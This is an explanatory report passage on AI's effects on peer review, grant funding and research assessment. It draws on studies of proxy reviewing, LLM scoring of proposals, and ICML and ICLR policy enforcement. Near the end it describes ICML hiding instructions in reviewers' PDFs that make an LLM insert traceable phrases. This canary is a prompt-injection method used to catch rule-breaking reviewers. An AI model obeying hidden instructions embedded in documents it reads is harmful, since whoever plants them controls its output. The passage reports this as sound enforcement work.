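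The shift toward proxy assessment would be easy to miss at first, because reviewers initially become more careful and *y* falls from 0.40 to about 0.37. Meanwhile, authors move to acceptance-oriented research, and once more than half of them have done so, reviewers turn to proxies. Making papers harder to produce again might come too late, because once *x* + *y* is above 1, the community ends in proxy assessment even if *α* returns to −1.

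Liu and colleagues present the model as a mechanism, not a forecast for any conference, and the inputs in their examples are illustrative too. Nobody knows what *x* and *y* are at a real conference, or even whether *β* and *κ* are positive. Showing that *β* is positive would require evidence that exploratory research does relatively worse under proxy assessment. The rewriting experiments cannot provide this evidence because they kept the research the same. If every new author also had to review, *κ* might be zero, because the number of reviewers would grow with the number of papers.

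The outlook depends partly on the assumptions. When Liu and colleagues limited the number of papers a conference could accept, a community that started out mostly careful kept its careful reviewers, although about a quarter of its authors ended up doing acceptance-oriented research. When acceptance-oriented authors could instead write twice as many papers as the others, careful review was no longer stable. The second result is more worrying because AI may well increase output as well as cut costs.

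The model also leaves open whether proxy assessment is worse for science. In Liu and colleagues' main example, the conference accepts 65% of submissions in either outcome. If an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 60% as much as an exploratory one, the accepted papers are worth 40% less in total under proxy assessment, a loss that publication counts do not reflect. If it is worth 20% more, science benefits from the shortcuts.

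### Audits, rewards and temporary support

One remedy in the model is to have extra reviewers carefully audit a share of submissions and make the final decision on them. If the share is above 1 + *α*/*β*, exploratory research is worthwhile even if everyone else relies on proxies, so the community recovers from any mixed starting point. In the simple example, this threshold was 50% before papers became easier to produce and is 80% afterwards, which is more than a large conference could audit. A community near the boundary needs far fewer audits. For example, auditing a third of submissions would bring the one at *x* = 0.4 and *y* = 0.4 back to careful review. The auditors have to come from outside the existing reviewer pool, or the remaining reviewers will be even more overworked.

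A conference could also reward careful reviewing with money or professional credit. To guarantee recovery, the reward must be greater than *γ* + *κ*, the most a reviewer can gain from proxy assessment. In practice, it is difficult to tell which reviewers have been careful. A long AI-written report can look like hard work, so rewarding reviews that look good could encourage proxy assessment.

Bergstrom and Gross recommend considering paying reviewers because a journal that pays can hire more good reviewers when submissions rise, and so keep its reviews accurate. They report that recent trials of modest payments have made reviewing faster, at least in the short run. One risk is that people who now review out of duty will decide the fee is not worth their time.

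Editors could also reject more papers without review. In Bergstrom and Gross's model of a single journal, this benefits authors, readers and reviewers, provided the editor's first impression is reasonably accurate. Journals that share reviewers have too little reason to do it, because each gets the full benefit of a review, while the resulting reviewer fatigue affects them all. *Buying the Right to Monitor* recommends that journals raise their standard for accepting reviewed papers before AI-assisted reviewing becomes common, but warns against raising it automatically afterwards.

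Support for careful review need not be permanent. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, 80% of authors and reviewers took shortcuts at the start, and careful reviewers then received a temporary reward. Careful review kept spreading after the reward ended if it had lasted at least 43 units of the model's time; otherwise, the shortcuts returned. These units do not correspond to months or years, so a real conference would have to decide when to end the reward by watching how people behaved. A funder that stopped a promising scheme too early could lose its gains.

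### If AI makes checking cheaper

AI could also reverse the loop by making papers easier to check. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that this should be AI's main role in peer review. The paper defines verification pressure as the work needed to check every claim divided by the amount of checking a field can do. At a pressure of 2, reviewers can check only half the claims.

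In their model, authors divide their effort between doing sound science and making the paper look good. Looking good helps only if nobody checks the paper, so effort spent on appearance helps more as checking gets rarer. If it helps more than even the first and most productive bit of scientific effort, a rational author makes no scientific effort. This condition does not depend on how good the field's judgements have been so far, so a conference could keep a good reputation for some time after its authors had stopped making scientific effort.

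You et al. conclude that AI which imitates human reviews makes things worse, because it produces more scores without more checks. They propose using AI as an auditor that tests papers' claims and leaves evidence people can inspect.

*AI-Augmented Research* compares how much AI reduces the effort of writing with how much it reduces the time needed to check. Suppose AI halves the effort of writing. If checking time falls by only a third, readers check a narrower range of authors, ignoring more little-known authors and trusting more established ones without checking. If checking time falls by three quarters, they check a wider range. So even a large improvement in checking can fail to help little-known authors if the effort of writing falls faster.

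The best AI systems already find most of the planted errors in some tests, so cheaper checking seems realistic. Access to more than the finished paper also helps. In an audit of AI-generated research that Liu and colleagues cite, an auditor detected hidden flaws in the methods with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscript alone, and 81.5% with the code, logs and other records of the work. Conferences could make checks by people or models much more effective by requiring these records.

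Another experiment gives less reason to leave the checks to AI. Wang and colleagues describe a randomised study, published in 2026, in which 103 teams tried to establish whether social science results could be reproduced. Teams working without AI succeeded 94% of the time, teams with AI assistance 91%, and teams led by AI about 37%, though newer models may do better.

Authors can also learn to satisfy an AI checker. At NeurIPS 2024, an AI assistant helped authors comply with the conference's checklist, but You and colleagues note that authors could get past it with made-up justifications. A checker that reads only what authors write about their work does not examine the work itself. One that reruns the analysis is harder to fool, but some fields have no analysis to rerun. Checking a proof can take months but usually settles whether it is correct, while repeating a noisy experiment can take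 as long and still be inconclusive. AI that makes checking faster would therefore help mathematics more than it would help fields where even careful checks are inconclusive.

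## How AI may change who gets research money

AI can affect who gets research money by changing the applications researchers write, how funders judge them, and the papers universities submit to national assessments such as the REF, which influence block grants. Most of the evidence is about applications. Researchers have also tested how well language models rank grant proposals, but there seems to be no study yet of AI's effect on block grants.

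### AI-assisted applications at two US agencies

Funders rarely publish the applications they reject, so public records cannot show whether AI helps people win grants. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore collected confidential proposals from two large American research universities. About 1,600 had gone to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields outside medicine, and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), for projects due to start between 2021 and 2025. The researchers added the public abstracts of all the awards, about 131,000, that the two agencies made for the same years.

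Nobody had recorded which applicants used AI, so Qian and colleagues estimated it from the words in each abstract. They took abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and then write it out again. This showed how often each word appears in human sentences and in AI sentences. If those shares are *p* and *q*, and AI wrote a share *α* of the sentences in a new text, the word should appear in a share

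(1 − *α*)*p* + *αq*

of them. Suppose a word appears in 2% of human sentences, 10% of AI sentences and 3.6% of the sentences in a large batch of new abstracts. Then *α* is 20%. The real method finds the *α* that best fits many words at once.

By this estimate, AI use rose sharply from 2023. Individual abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and one with an *α* of around 10% to 15%. The method covers only the abstract, so an applicant who got the idea for a project from a chatbot but wrote the abstract without AI would look like a non-user.

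Qian and colleagues then measured each abstract's semantic distinctiveness, or how much its content differs from work the same agency has recently funded. They used a program called SPECTER2 to convert each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its content. They averaged the distance between an abstract and every abstract the agency had funded the year before, then ranked the results from 0 to 100 within each year. A low rank means the project resembles what the agency already funds.

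The table compares abstracts with fairly high AI use (the 75th percentile of *α*) with abstracts with fairly low use (the 25th).

| Outcome | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | about 5 percentile points lower | about 4 percentile points lower |
| Chance of winning funding | no significant difference | about 4 percentage points higher |
| Papers from funded projects | no significant difference | about 5% more |

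Submitted proposals with more AI use were also less distinctive at both agencies. NIH projects whose proposals showed more AI use produced more papers but not significantly more that were highly cited, though the researchers could follow the projects for only one or two years. A researcher who uses AI to write proposals probably uses it to write papers too, so the extra 5% may reflect faster writing rather than better projects.

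### Why the link may not be causal

Qian and colleagues compared each investigator's proposals with one another to see whether those showing more AI use did better. Someone who always uses AI and always wins provides no evidence either way. Comparing AI users with other applicants would be misleading, because users might be younger, better connected or in busier fields. Comparing proposals by the same person removes the effect of anything about that person that stays the same, such as talent or reputation. The analysis also allows for the year, the field and the amount of money.

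Choices that vary from one proposal to the next could still affect the results. A researcher might use AI to draft a proposal for a safe follow-up study, but write a risky proposal by hand. The safe proposal would then contain more AI text, be less distinctive and perhaps have a better chance of funding, even if using AI affected neither its distinctiveness nor its chance of funding. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as associations.

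The researchers ruled out one other explanation, that AI prose makes every abstract look conventional. They measured the distinctiveness of the 2021 abstracts before and after GPT-3.5 rewrote them, and the average hardly changed. The lower distinctiveness therefore probably reflects the content of the projects. Either AI draws people towards familiar projects, or people use it more when they already have a familiar project in mind. The headline of Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) implies the first explanation, which the study does not show. A project can also be original and still resemble recently funded work.

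The result also depends somewhat on how the researchers detected AI text. When they repeated the analysis with a detector based on Google's Gemini, the link with distinctiveness was no longer significant. They suggest that the Gemini model was a poor match for the tools people used in 2023, when ChatGPT dominated. That is plausible, but the finding is still less secure than the agreement across all the proposals and awards suggests.

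Qian says in Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants study finds* (2026) that, to the team's knowledge, both agencies rely on human reviewers. The NIH advantage therefore does not come from AI judges. The researchers speculate, but did not test, that NIH reviewers may give more credit to incremental projects that look easy to carry out, and that AI helps applicants write proposals of that kind.

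If an agency funds one application in five, an extra 4 percentage points would raise an applicant's chance from 20% to 24%. The budget is fixed, so if AI caused the gain, it left less money for applicants who used less AI. The advantage should shrink as more people use the tools, because reviewers can't favor every application, but any narrowing of the range of projects would remain.

### More applications, closer scores

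Funders are receiving far more applications than before ChatGPT. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute collected figures from 12 funders in Europe, North America, Asia and Australia. Applications to these funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Applications for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships for early-career researchers rose by 142%. Rees and Wilsdon say it is not yet possible to tell how much of the increase is due to AI.

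Applications to UKRI have risen by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants has halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. These figures imply that the success rate has fallen by more than 70%. AI did not cause the cut in the number of grants, and some of the rise in applications may have come before ChatGPT.

Even if AI makes applications faster to write, applicants may not spend less time for each grant they win. The average time spent per grant is the time an application takes divided by the success rate. If applications rise by 57% and the number of grants stays the same, the success rate falls to 64% of its old level (1/1.57). Researchers then spend less time per grant only if AI saves them more than 36% of the time on each application. Those who write without AI spend 57% more time per grant, assuming they succeed as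 often as everybody else. Reviewers also have 57% more applications to read.

Applications also score more alike. The share of Marie Curie fellowship applications that fell below the quality threshold dropped from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. In *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, Bulla and Mikula (2026) argue that because of AI, the form of a proposal no longer reflects its scientific substance, so reviewers can no longer make fine distinctions. They recommend that funders consider lotteries.

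Closer scores could make funding decisions more random. Suppose a single review has a reliability of 0.25, which is within the range that Hesselberg and colleagues found at Norwegian funders. Four reviews together then have a reliability of 0.57. If AI halves the variation in quality that reviewers can see, while reviewers disagree as much as before, the reliability of four reviews falls to 0.40. The funder would need eight reviews per application to get back to 0.57. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much AI has reduced the variation.

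How much this matters depends on why the scores are closer. If AI has helped weak applicants plan better studies, the applications really are closer in quality, and choosing the wrong one does less harm. If AI has only hidden the weaknesses, funders will support more bad projects without noticing. The Marie Curie figures fit both explanations, and reviewers may simply have become more generous.

### How well models rank applications

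Funders facing a flood of applications have an obvious option, which is to have AI read them. The largest test so far is *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026). UKRI gave the researchers 2,267 applications from 2023, along with the scores from reviewers and panel members. The applications had gone to two UKRI research councils, the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which paid for the study, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). To keep the applications confidential, the researchers had to work on a secure system with no internet access, using small and medium-sized models that anyone can download.

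The best model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which scored each application ten times with different wordings of the prompt. Its average score correlated at 0.26 with the average reviewer score. Given two applications, it picked the one the reviewers preferred 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the call. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, compared with 0.24 between reviewers.

The model is therefore somewhat less accurate than a single reviewer, who is not very accurate either. If merit is again defined as the average verdict of an unlimited number of reviewers, a single reviewer's scores correlate with merit at √0.24, or 0.49, and Gemma's at 0.19/0.49, or about 0.38. If a funder could support 20 of 100 applications, a single reviewer would find 43% of the best 20, Gemma 37% and a lottery 20%.

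The model did much worse at matching the funding panels' scores. Its correlation with individual panel members was only 0.14, compared with 0.38 between members. The comparison is unfair to the model, because the members had all seen the same reviews before scoring, which probably brought their scores closer together. The model also had only the sections on the vision and the approach, not those on the team or the budget. A stronger model with the full application might do better. But many funders would not send confidential applications to an outside company, so the best models may not be available to them.

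In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) found similar results using 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which are public under Swedish law. Scores from six downloadable models had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores, and the highest was 0.33, for Gemma 3 27B reading only titles and summaries. Where two panels had scored the same application, their scores correlated at 0.62, but there were only 26 such cases. Reading the whole proposal did not clearly help the models, and Sandström and Thelwall call the models' scores pattern-based guesses.

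These applications are famous because Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed in 1997 that women had to be much more productive than men to get the same score. The experts' scores are therefore an imperfect standard for judging models. A model that matched them would reproduce the bias, and some of the disagreement between models and experts may arise because the models' scores are less biased. Sandström and Thelwall removed personal details before the models read the applications, but did not test whether the models' scores were fairer to women.

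Liu and colleagues report a study of 139 Austrian proposals in which Diogo Machado (2026) found that human evaluators were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as more novel. GPT-4o showed no such preference, though this does not mean it penalized novelty. The sample is small and the model dates from 2024. If newer models behave the same way, a funder that relied on them would lose some of its human reviewers' preference for new ideas.

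### Models that prefer AI-written proposals

An AI judge could also favor applicants who write with AI. *Scientific Text Analysis with Robots applied to observatory proposals* (2024) reports an early test on requests for telescope time. ChatGPT graded the original proposals 0.58 points higher than human reviewers did. The gap grew to 0.99 points after ChatGPT edited the proposals, because it graded the edited versions higher and human reviewers graded them slightly lower.

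Newer models show a similar preference. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave research proposals from people working with AI an average score of 3.94, compared with 3.76 for proposals from people working together. Human judges gave the two groups nearly the same scores (3.45 and 3.41). Even a small difference in average scores can matter at a cut-off. If a funder shortlisted every proposal that GPT-4.1 scored at 4 or above, it would take 41.7% of the AI-assisted proposals and 23.5% of the others.

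*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) compared one-page proposals written by people and by AI from the same scientific ideas. For each project, a person wrote one version and AI wrote three, giving 32 proposals in total. All four AI reviewers scored the AI versions about a point higher. People had supplied all the ideas, so better ideas cannot explain the difference. But the AI versions may have been better planned, so the result does not prove that the models simply prefer their own style. At machine learning conferences, an apparent preference for AI-assisted papers mostly disappeared once Sharma and colleagues allowed for differences in the papers' quality. Nobody has done a comparable analysis on a large set of real grant applications.

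### Sifting applications before review

Models with modest accuracy may be more useful for triage, where they only have to spot weak applications. On the estimate above, a funder that discarded the bottom half of applications by Gemma's ranking would lose about 29% of the best fifth, while discarding only the bottom tenth would lose about 3%. Discarding fewer applications would also save less, and the funder would still need to protect the few good ones ranked near the bottom.

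In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) explain that wrongful rejections matter most at the screening stage because expert reviewers can still reject a weak proposal that gets through, but never read a strong one that is screened out. They tested two automatic methods on the objectives of 959 proposals to a national programme in India, from which a committee had chosen 323 for expert review. An unnamed language model wrongly excluded 175 of the 323 (54%), compared with 68 (21%) for a list of keywords chosen for the programme.

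The model was stricter than the keyword list and also worse at recognizing the proposals the committee chose. The keyword list passed 126 more proposals than the model did, and 107 more of the committee's choices. Overall accuracy hid this problem. The model's decisions were correct for 72% of the proposals, only six percentage points above the 66% that a program would have achieved by rejecting every proposal.

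The study is still weak evidence against language models in general. The researchers combined the model with fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain phrases, and those rules may have caused some of the wrongful rejections. The system also judged whether a proposal fitted the programme's priorities, not how good it was. The same model with a more permissive prompt might have done much better, but a funder could find out only by testing it against human decisions.

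The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain already uses language models for triage. According to Sandström and Thelwall, it sends the proposals with the lowest AI scores to two experts for a quick look, and rejects a proposal at this stage only if both agree that it is weak. All the others get three detailed expert reviews. The model therefore cannot reject a proposal by itself, which avoids the worst problem in the Indian test. However, experts who know that a proposal was sent to them because of its low score may still expect it to be bad.

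The foundation has reduced the number of reviews only slightly. This is unsurprising, because the safeguard takes experts' time. If a quick look takes a third as long as a detailed review, the two quick looks at each flagged proposal take two thirds as long as one review. Rejecting a proposal saves three detailed reviews, so the screening saves time overall only if the experts reject more than 22% of the proposals that the model flags.

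### What funders allow

Most funders' rules restrict AI more strictly in judging applications than in writing them. Qian and colleagues report that the NSF encourages applicants to disclose their use of generative AI and holds them responsible for accuracy and originality. The NIH went further in July 2025, announcing that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' own original work. It also limited each scientist to six applications a year, according to *AI drafted proposals win more NIH funding*, a page by Granted AI, which sells grant-writing software. The limit reduces the number of applications from the most prolific applicants without requiring the agency to work out who used AI.

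*AI grant application policies*, a guide by the software company thesify, says the European Research Council does not let reviewers use AI to summarise proposals, assess their merit or draft evaluations. The guide also says that the NSF warns reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools the agency has not approved, and that UKRI expects applicants and assessors to be open about their use of AI.

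Funders accept administrative uses of AI more readily. Nagarajappa and colleagues list several, including the Swiss National Science Foundation's use of machine learning to match proposals with reviewers and the Novo Nordisk Foundation's automated tracking of what its grants produce. People still make the funding decisions, though a poor match between proposal and reviewer can affect them.

UKRI is also opening up data on up to 2,000 proposals so that researchers can test whether generative AI could ease the burden of review. Reviewers decline about nine in ten of its requests, according to a personal communication that Sandström and Thelwall cite. UKRI allocates more than £8 billion a year, so even a small systematic error could redirect a lot of money.

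Thelwall, Pride and colleagues suggest that a model might replace one reviewer at the first stage, identify applications whose reviewers were all unusually harsh, or allocate grants too small to justify the cost of expert review. They would not use the scores at the final panel stage. In *Fair or Flawed?*, Sikimić (2025) also favours using AI in addition to ordinary review, with reviewers free to override it.

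Thelwall and co-authors point out that any of these uses would change who is responsible. UKRI now designs the process and largely leaves the verdicts to academics, but if it replaced reviewers with a model, it would have to answer for the results itself. They also worry that the companies behind commercial models could influence decisions on politically sensitive research, such as work on gender identity. If the funder runs a model on its own computers, a company has less chance to change the results later, but the model can still carry biases from its training.

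### Newcomers and established researchers

AI should help people who have good ideas but little experience writing grant applications. A chatbot can give anyone some of the advice that a large university's grants office provides, and can make awkward English fluent. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest increases in preprints among authors who probably have the most difficulty with English, so a similar benefit in grant writing is plausible.

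Direct evidence on whether AI changes who gets research money is very weak. Rybiński (2025) argues that ChatGPT lowers barriers for junior and under-represented researchers, based on four applications, two of which succeeded. The usual success rate for such grants is 10% to 20%, and at those rates at least two of four applications would succeed by chance 5% to 18% of the time. Qian and colleagues cannot settle the question either, because they compared researchers with themselves and both of their universities were large research institutions.

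How funders respond to AI could affect newcomers more than the tools themselves. Rees and Wilsdon think funders should rely less on written proposals and more on the applicants, their teams and their past and current research. They suggest that AI could profile each candidate from their publications, collaborations and career path, and use the profiles to draw up a shortlist. A track record is harder to fake than a proposal, and checking it may take less of reviewers' time.

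But newcomers have short track records, and some applicants have had fewer chances to build one because they took career breaks or worked at poorer universities. A funder that adopted this proposal could end up giving more to people who have already had grants. It might avoid this by holding separate competitions for new researchers or judging achievements relative to opportunities. Without such measures, AI could make it easier for outsiders to write a strong application but do little for their chances of funding, because funders would no longer give applications much weight.

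Austria's science fund, the FWF, has tried nearly the opposite approach in its 1000 Ideas programme, which gives small grants for risky research. The FWF hides applicants' names from reviewers and holds a lottery among some of the proposals that pass a quality threshold. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF’s 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) found that past citations mattered less under the lottery, while signs of novelty mattered more. Applicants accepted the lottery more readily than one might expect, though it remained contested. The programme suggests how a funder could deal with many similar-looking applications without favouring established researchers, although it was not a response to AI.

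When applications take little effort to write, a lottery favors people who submit many of them. Every proposal above the threshold has the same chance, so an applicant who submits three adequate proposals has nearly three times the chance of someone who submits a single excellent one. A funder that used lotteries widely would probably need to limit applications per person, as the NIH does.

### Unusual projects

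Unusual projects already fare poorly under human review, even without AI. *Highly novel research proposals ‘being systematically rejected’*, in Times Higher Education, describes research in which evaluators ranked 150 proposals. On average, a proposal in an evaluator's own speciality dropped about 30 places, and highly novel proposals dropped by a similar amount.

*Breaking the gatekeepers* argues that AI could do better than human panels because it can compare a proposal with the whole scientific literature and has no stake in a field's existing ideas. Qian and colleagues have used software to measure how far proposals depart from earlier work. Christoph Riedl, who worked on the study of novelty penalties, has suggested that funders measure novelty and consider it when deciding what to fund.

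A proposal can differ from earlier work because the idea is new or because other researchers have already seen why it would fail, so distance from earlier work doesn't by itself show promise. Applicants who knew that a program rewarded distance could also have AI add unusual combinations of topics to their proposals. It would be safer to measure distance across a funder's whole portfolio. If funded projects became less distinctive each year, the funder could set aside some money for unusual ones and have people choose among them.

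Without such a correction, the main risk to unusual projects comes from several small effects that all work against them. AI-assisted proposals tend to be closer to recently funded work, and AI judges may give novelty less credit than people do. If funders choose from this narrower set, the winning proposals will be among the examples that next year's applicants can imitate. There is some evidence for each step except the last, which is inference. Finding out whether the range of projects keeps shrinking would take several years of data on both rejected and successful applications.

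### Block grants and the choices universities make

AI can influence block grants even if no REF panellist uses it. Some universities already have AI score their staff's papers, and those scores may affect which papers a department submits. Suppose a department submits 40 papers, and the panel would give four stars to 6 of them, three stars to 14 and fewer to the rest. Under the formula described earlier, these papers earn 38 units of funding (6 × 4 + 14). If an AI score leads the department to replace a four-star paper with a three-star one, its papers earn 35 units, or 8% less.

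A department that already reads its papers carefully is unlikely to make many such mistakes, and AI might help it spot a strong paper that its readers underrated. Sandström and Thelwall note that medium-sized models can run, though slowly, on an ordinary personal computer, so price need not stop poorer universities from using them. But a rich university can more easily afford to have experts grade a few hundred papers and check where the model goes wrong.

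That advantage matters because universities compete for a limited amount of money. If they all used the same model and made the same mistakes, their shares might hardly change. Their shares would change mainly if some universities corrected the mistakes and others did not. This is inference, and the REF's published results will not show whether it happens, because they do not include the papers a university considered but left out.

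Fields that AI is bad at scoring, mainly the arts and humanities, could lose more from decisions inside universities. If a university uses the scores only to choose among its history papers, scoring errors mostly lead to bad choices of papers. But if it also compares history with chemistry, any tendency to score history lower takes money or posts away from historians. A university receives its block grant as a lump sum, so the grant doesn't prevent this. There is no evidence that universities divide money this way, but one that already had scores for all its staff's papers could start at almost no cost.

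## Whether limits on AI use hold

All three views on AI in research assessment assume that someone can decide how much AI use to allow. If reviewers use whatever tools they like without disclosing it, panels cannot treat AI scores as minor evidence, and journals cannot set an AI review alongside independent human ones. The best evidence on whether reviewers follow the rules comes from machine learning conferences, which have set limits, tested them and punished people who broke them.

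### Two policies at ICML 2026

ICML received 24,661 papers for its 2026 conference and had 17,886 reviewers. Its main track used two policies on LLMs at once. One banned them at every stage of reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or draft the review.

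In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a ban on LLM use and a policy permitting it. For 29% of main-track papers, authors insisted on the ban, and for the rest they accepted either policy. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred permission and half would accept either. This flexibility allowed the researchers to test both policies without overriding anyone's wishes.

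They randomised both papers and reviewers. First, they moved a random tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy to the ban. Then they took reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed permission, and randomly put 1,008 under the ban and 912 under permission. They compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers.

The policies made almost no difference to the outcome. In the first comparison, the conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% when AI use was allowed. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, and reviewers' confidence was 3.57 and 3.55 out of 5. The second comparison also found almost no difference in scores or confidence. Reviews were longer when AI use was allowed, by about 7% in the first comparison and 5.5% in the second. In the first comparison, area chairs also rated these reviews slightly better,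 though adjusting for review length halved the difference. They did not rate them better in the second.

The first comparison was weaker than it looks because reviewers under the ban could also review papers under permission. The conference's totals imply that only about 60% of those papers' reviews came from reviewers with permission. The second comparison avoids this problem, so its similar result is reassuring.

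### The effect of a rule and the effect of AI

After the review process ended, 1,486 reviewers and area chairs answered an anonymous survey. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used an LLM. Of those allowed some LLM use, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as brainstorming feedback (24.2%) or drafting an outline or parts of the review (16.2%). Many blamed their workload or were unsure what was allowed. The true rates may be higher, because the organisers did not survey reviewers they had already caught, and people may not admit to breaking rules even anonymously.

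The experiment therefore compared two rules, both of which many reviewers broke, and not reviews written with and without AI. If a rule affects scores only by changing how many reviewers use AI, then

effect of the rule = (share using AI with permission − share using AI under the ban) × effect of using AI.

A rule that changes AI use in few reviews can have little effect on scores even if AI use itself has a large effect. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a group that was banned from using AI or a group that was permitted to use it. They then ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI text. It classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written in the banned group and 35.4% in the permitted group, so the rule changed AI use in about 13% of reviews. The difference in scores between the two groups was close to zero, but could plausibly have been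 as large as 0.07 points either way. AI use could therefore have raised or lowered a reviewer's score by about half a point out of 6 (0.07 divided by 0.13) without the experiment detecting it.

In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers with permission and 22.5% of those under the ban reported some AI use. With this gap of 69 percentage points, the same division gives a much tighter limit of 0.1 points. The two figures differ so much partly because the survey covers any use of AI, while Pangram detects only AI-written text. Pangram would find nothing if a reviewer asked a model to explain a theorem and then wrote the review alone. The experiment is better evidence that this kind of help is harmless than that AI-written reviews are harmless.

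Comparing the two groups also provides little evidence about the reviewers who worry conference organisers most, those who would hand the whole review to a model under either rule. They were as likely to be in one group as the other, so any damage they did would be equal in both.

The ban still seems to have changed behaviour. Among the surveyed reviewers, 22.5% of those under the ban reported using AI for any purpose, so at most that share reported using it to help judge a paper. Of those with permission to use AI, 36.5% admitted to uses that the policy forbade, most of which involved judgement. The gap is only suggestive, because the group with permission included reviewers who had asked for it, and those under the ban had more reason to hide their use. Even if many reviewers break a ban, it may leave more of the judging to people than a limited permission that many reviewers exceed.

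### How much of ICLR 2026 AI wrote

The most widely quoted figure on AI reviewing comes from the company that makes the AI detector Pangram. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that AI had fully generated 15,899 of the conference's reviews and had some part in more than half. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) found that the share of reviews classified as AI-generated rose every year from 2022 to 2025, reaching about 20% at ICLR and 12% at the journal *Nature Communications*, according to the summary in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026).

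Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing. It never labelled a fully human review as fully AI-generated among the reviews for ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT. Baumann and colleagues found that its 2026 labels flagged 50 of the 58 reviews that authors had complained were AI-generated. This is weaker support than it seems, because authors may be judging by the same mannerisms that Pangram detects, and because 58 reviews is a tiny number compared with all those it flagged.

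Limits on AI use are hard to enforce when people and AI write a review together. Saha, Juneja and colleagues tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). They took human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had models polish them, expand their main points into new reviews, or review the same papers from scratch. Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 98.3% of the reviews written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged none of the human ones. But it labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-generated, and GPTZero, another commercial detector, did so for 3.4%.

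Pangram also labelled more than 90% of the expanded reviews as AI-generated. A reviewer who reads a paper, notes four objections and has a model write them up has done much of the judging, though a model that also sees the paper may add to it. The 21% is therefore a better estimate of the share of reviews worded by AI than of the share whose judgments came from AI.

In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) tried to detect whether a review's ideas came from a person or from AI. Their program compares each claim in a review with claims in several AI reviews of the same paper, because AI reviews of a paper overlap more than human ones do. It also looks at the wording. On reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, it classed 5% as fully AI-generated, 61% as human reviews refined by AI and 34% as human. Pangram's model classed the same reviews as 24%, 32% and 44%, respectively.

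The true share for those reviews is unknown, but the tests suggest why the estimates differ. If 61% of the reviews were polished and Pangram mislabelled 3.1% of them, that would add only two percentage points to Sem-Detect's 5%. However, Saha and colleagues strictly instructed the polishing models to add nothing. With looser instructions, the models sometimes added content, and Pangram labelled around 20% of the results as AI-generated. At that rate, polishing would add 12 points. Sem-Detect also misses about a third of AI reviews from models it was not trained on, and correcting for that would raise its estimate to about 8%. The share of reviews whose judgements came from AI was probably well below 21%, but could easily have been 10%.

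Emi argues for a higher figure because reviews with more AI text came with higher scores, which should not happen if reviewers used AI only for wording. But hurried reviewers might be both more lenient and more likely to use AI, so the pattern does not show where a particular review's opinions came from.

Even a small error rate is too high for punishing individuals. If 61% of ICLR's 76,139 reviews were polished with AI, an error rate of 3.1% would mean about 1,400 wrongful accusations. Reviewers who write in a second language would probably suffer most, since they have the most reason to ask for help with their English.

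### What conferences did to reviewers

ICLR required reviewers to disclose any LLM use and held them responsible for what the LLM wrote. In November 2025, after the complaints about AI reviews, ICLR (2025) warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own papers rejected. It then ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs treated a flag as one sign of a poor review among others. ICLR says it will remove reviewers repeatedly flagged for low quality, but its account of the process mentions no papers rejected because their authors had posted AI reviews.

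ICML was able to be much harsher because it did not rely on judging prose. It hid instructions in the PDFs sent to reviewers under the ban. A human reader would not see them, but an LLM given the file would be told to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so an innocent reviewer had less than a one in ten billion chance of using a given pair. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000 in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

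The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people. The conference deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, who had to review because they were authors themselves. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool for using AI in more than half of their reviews. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* says that if other conferences or journals ask, the conference may give them the names of people who break its ethical rules.

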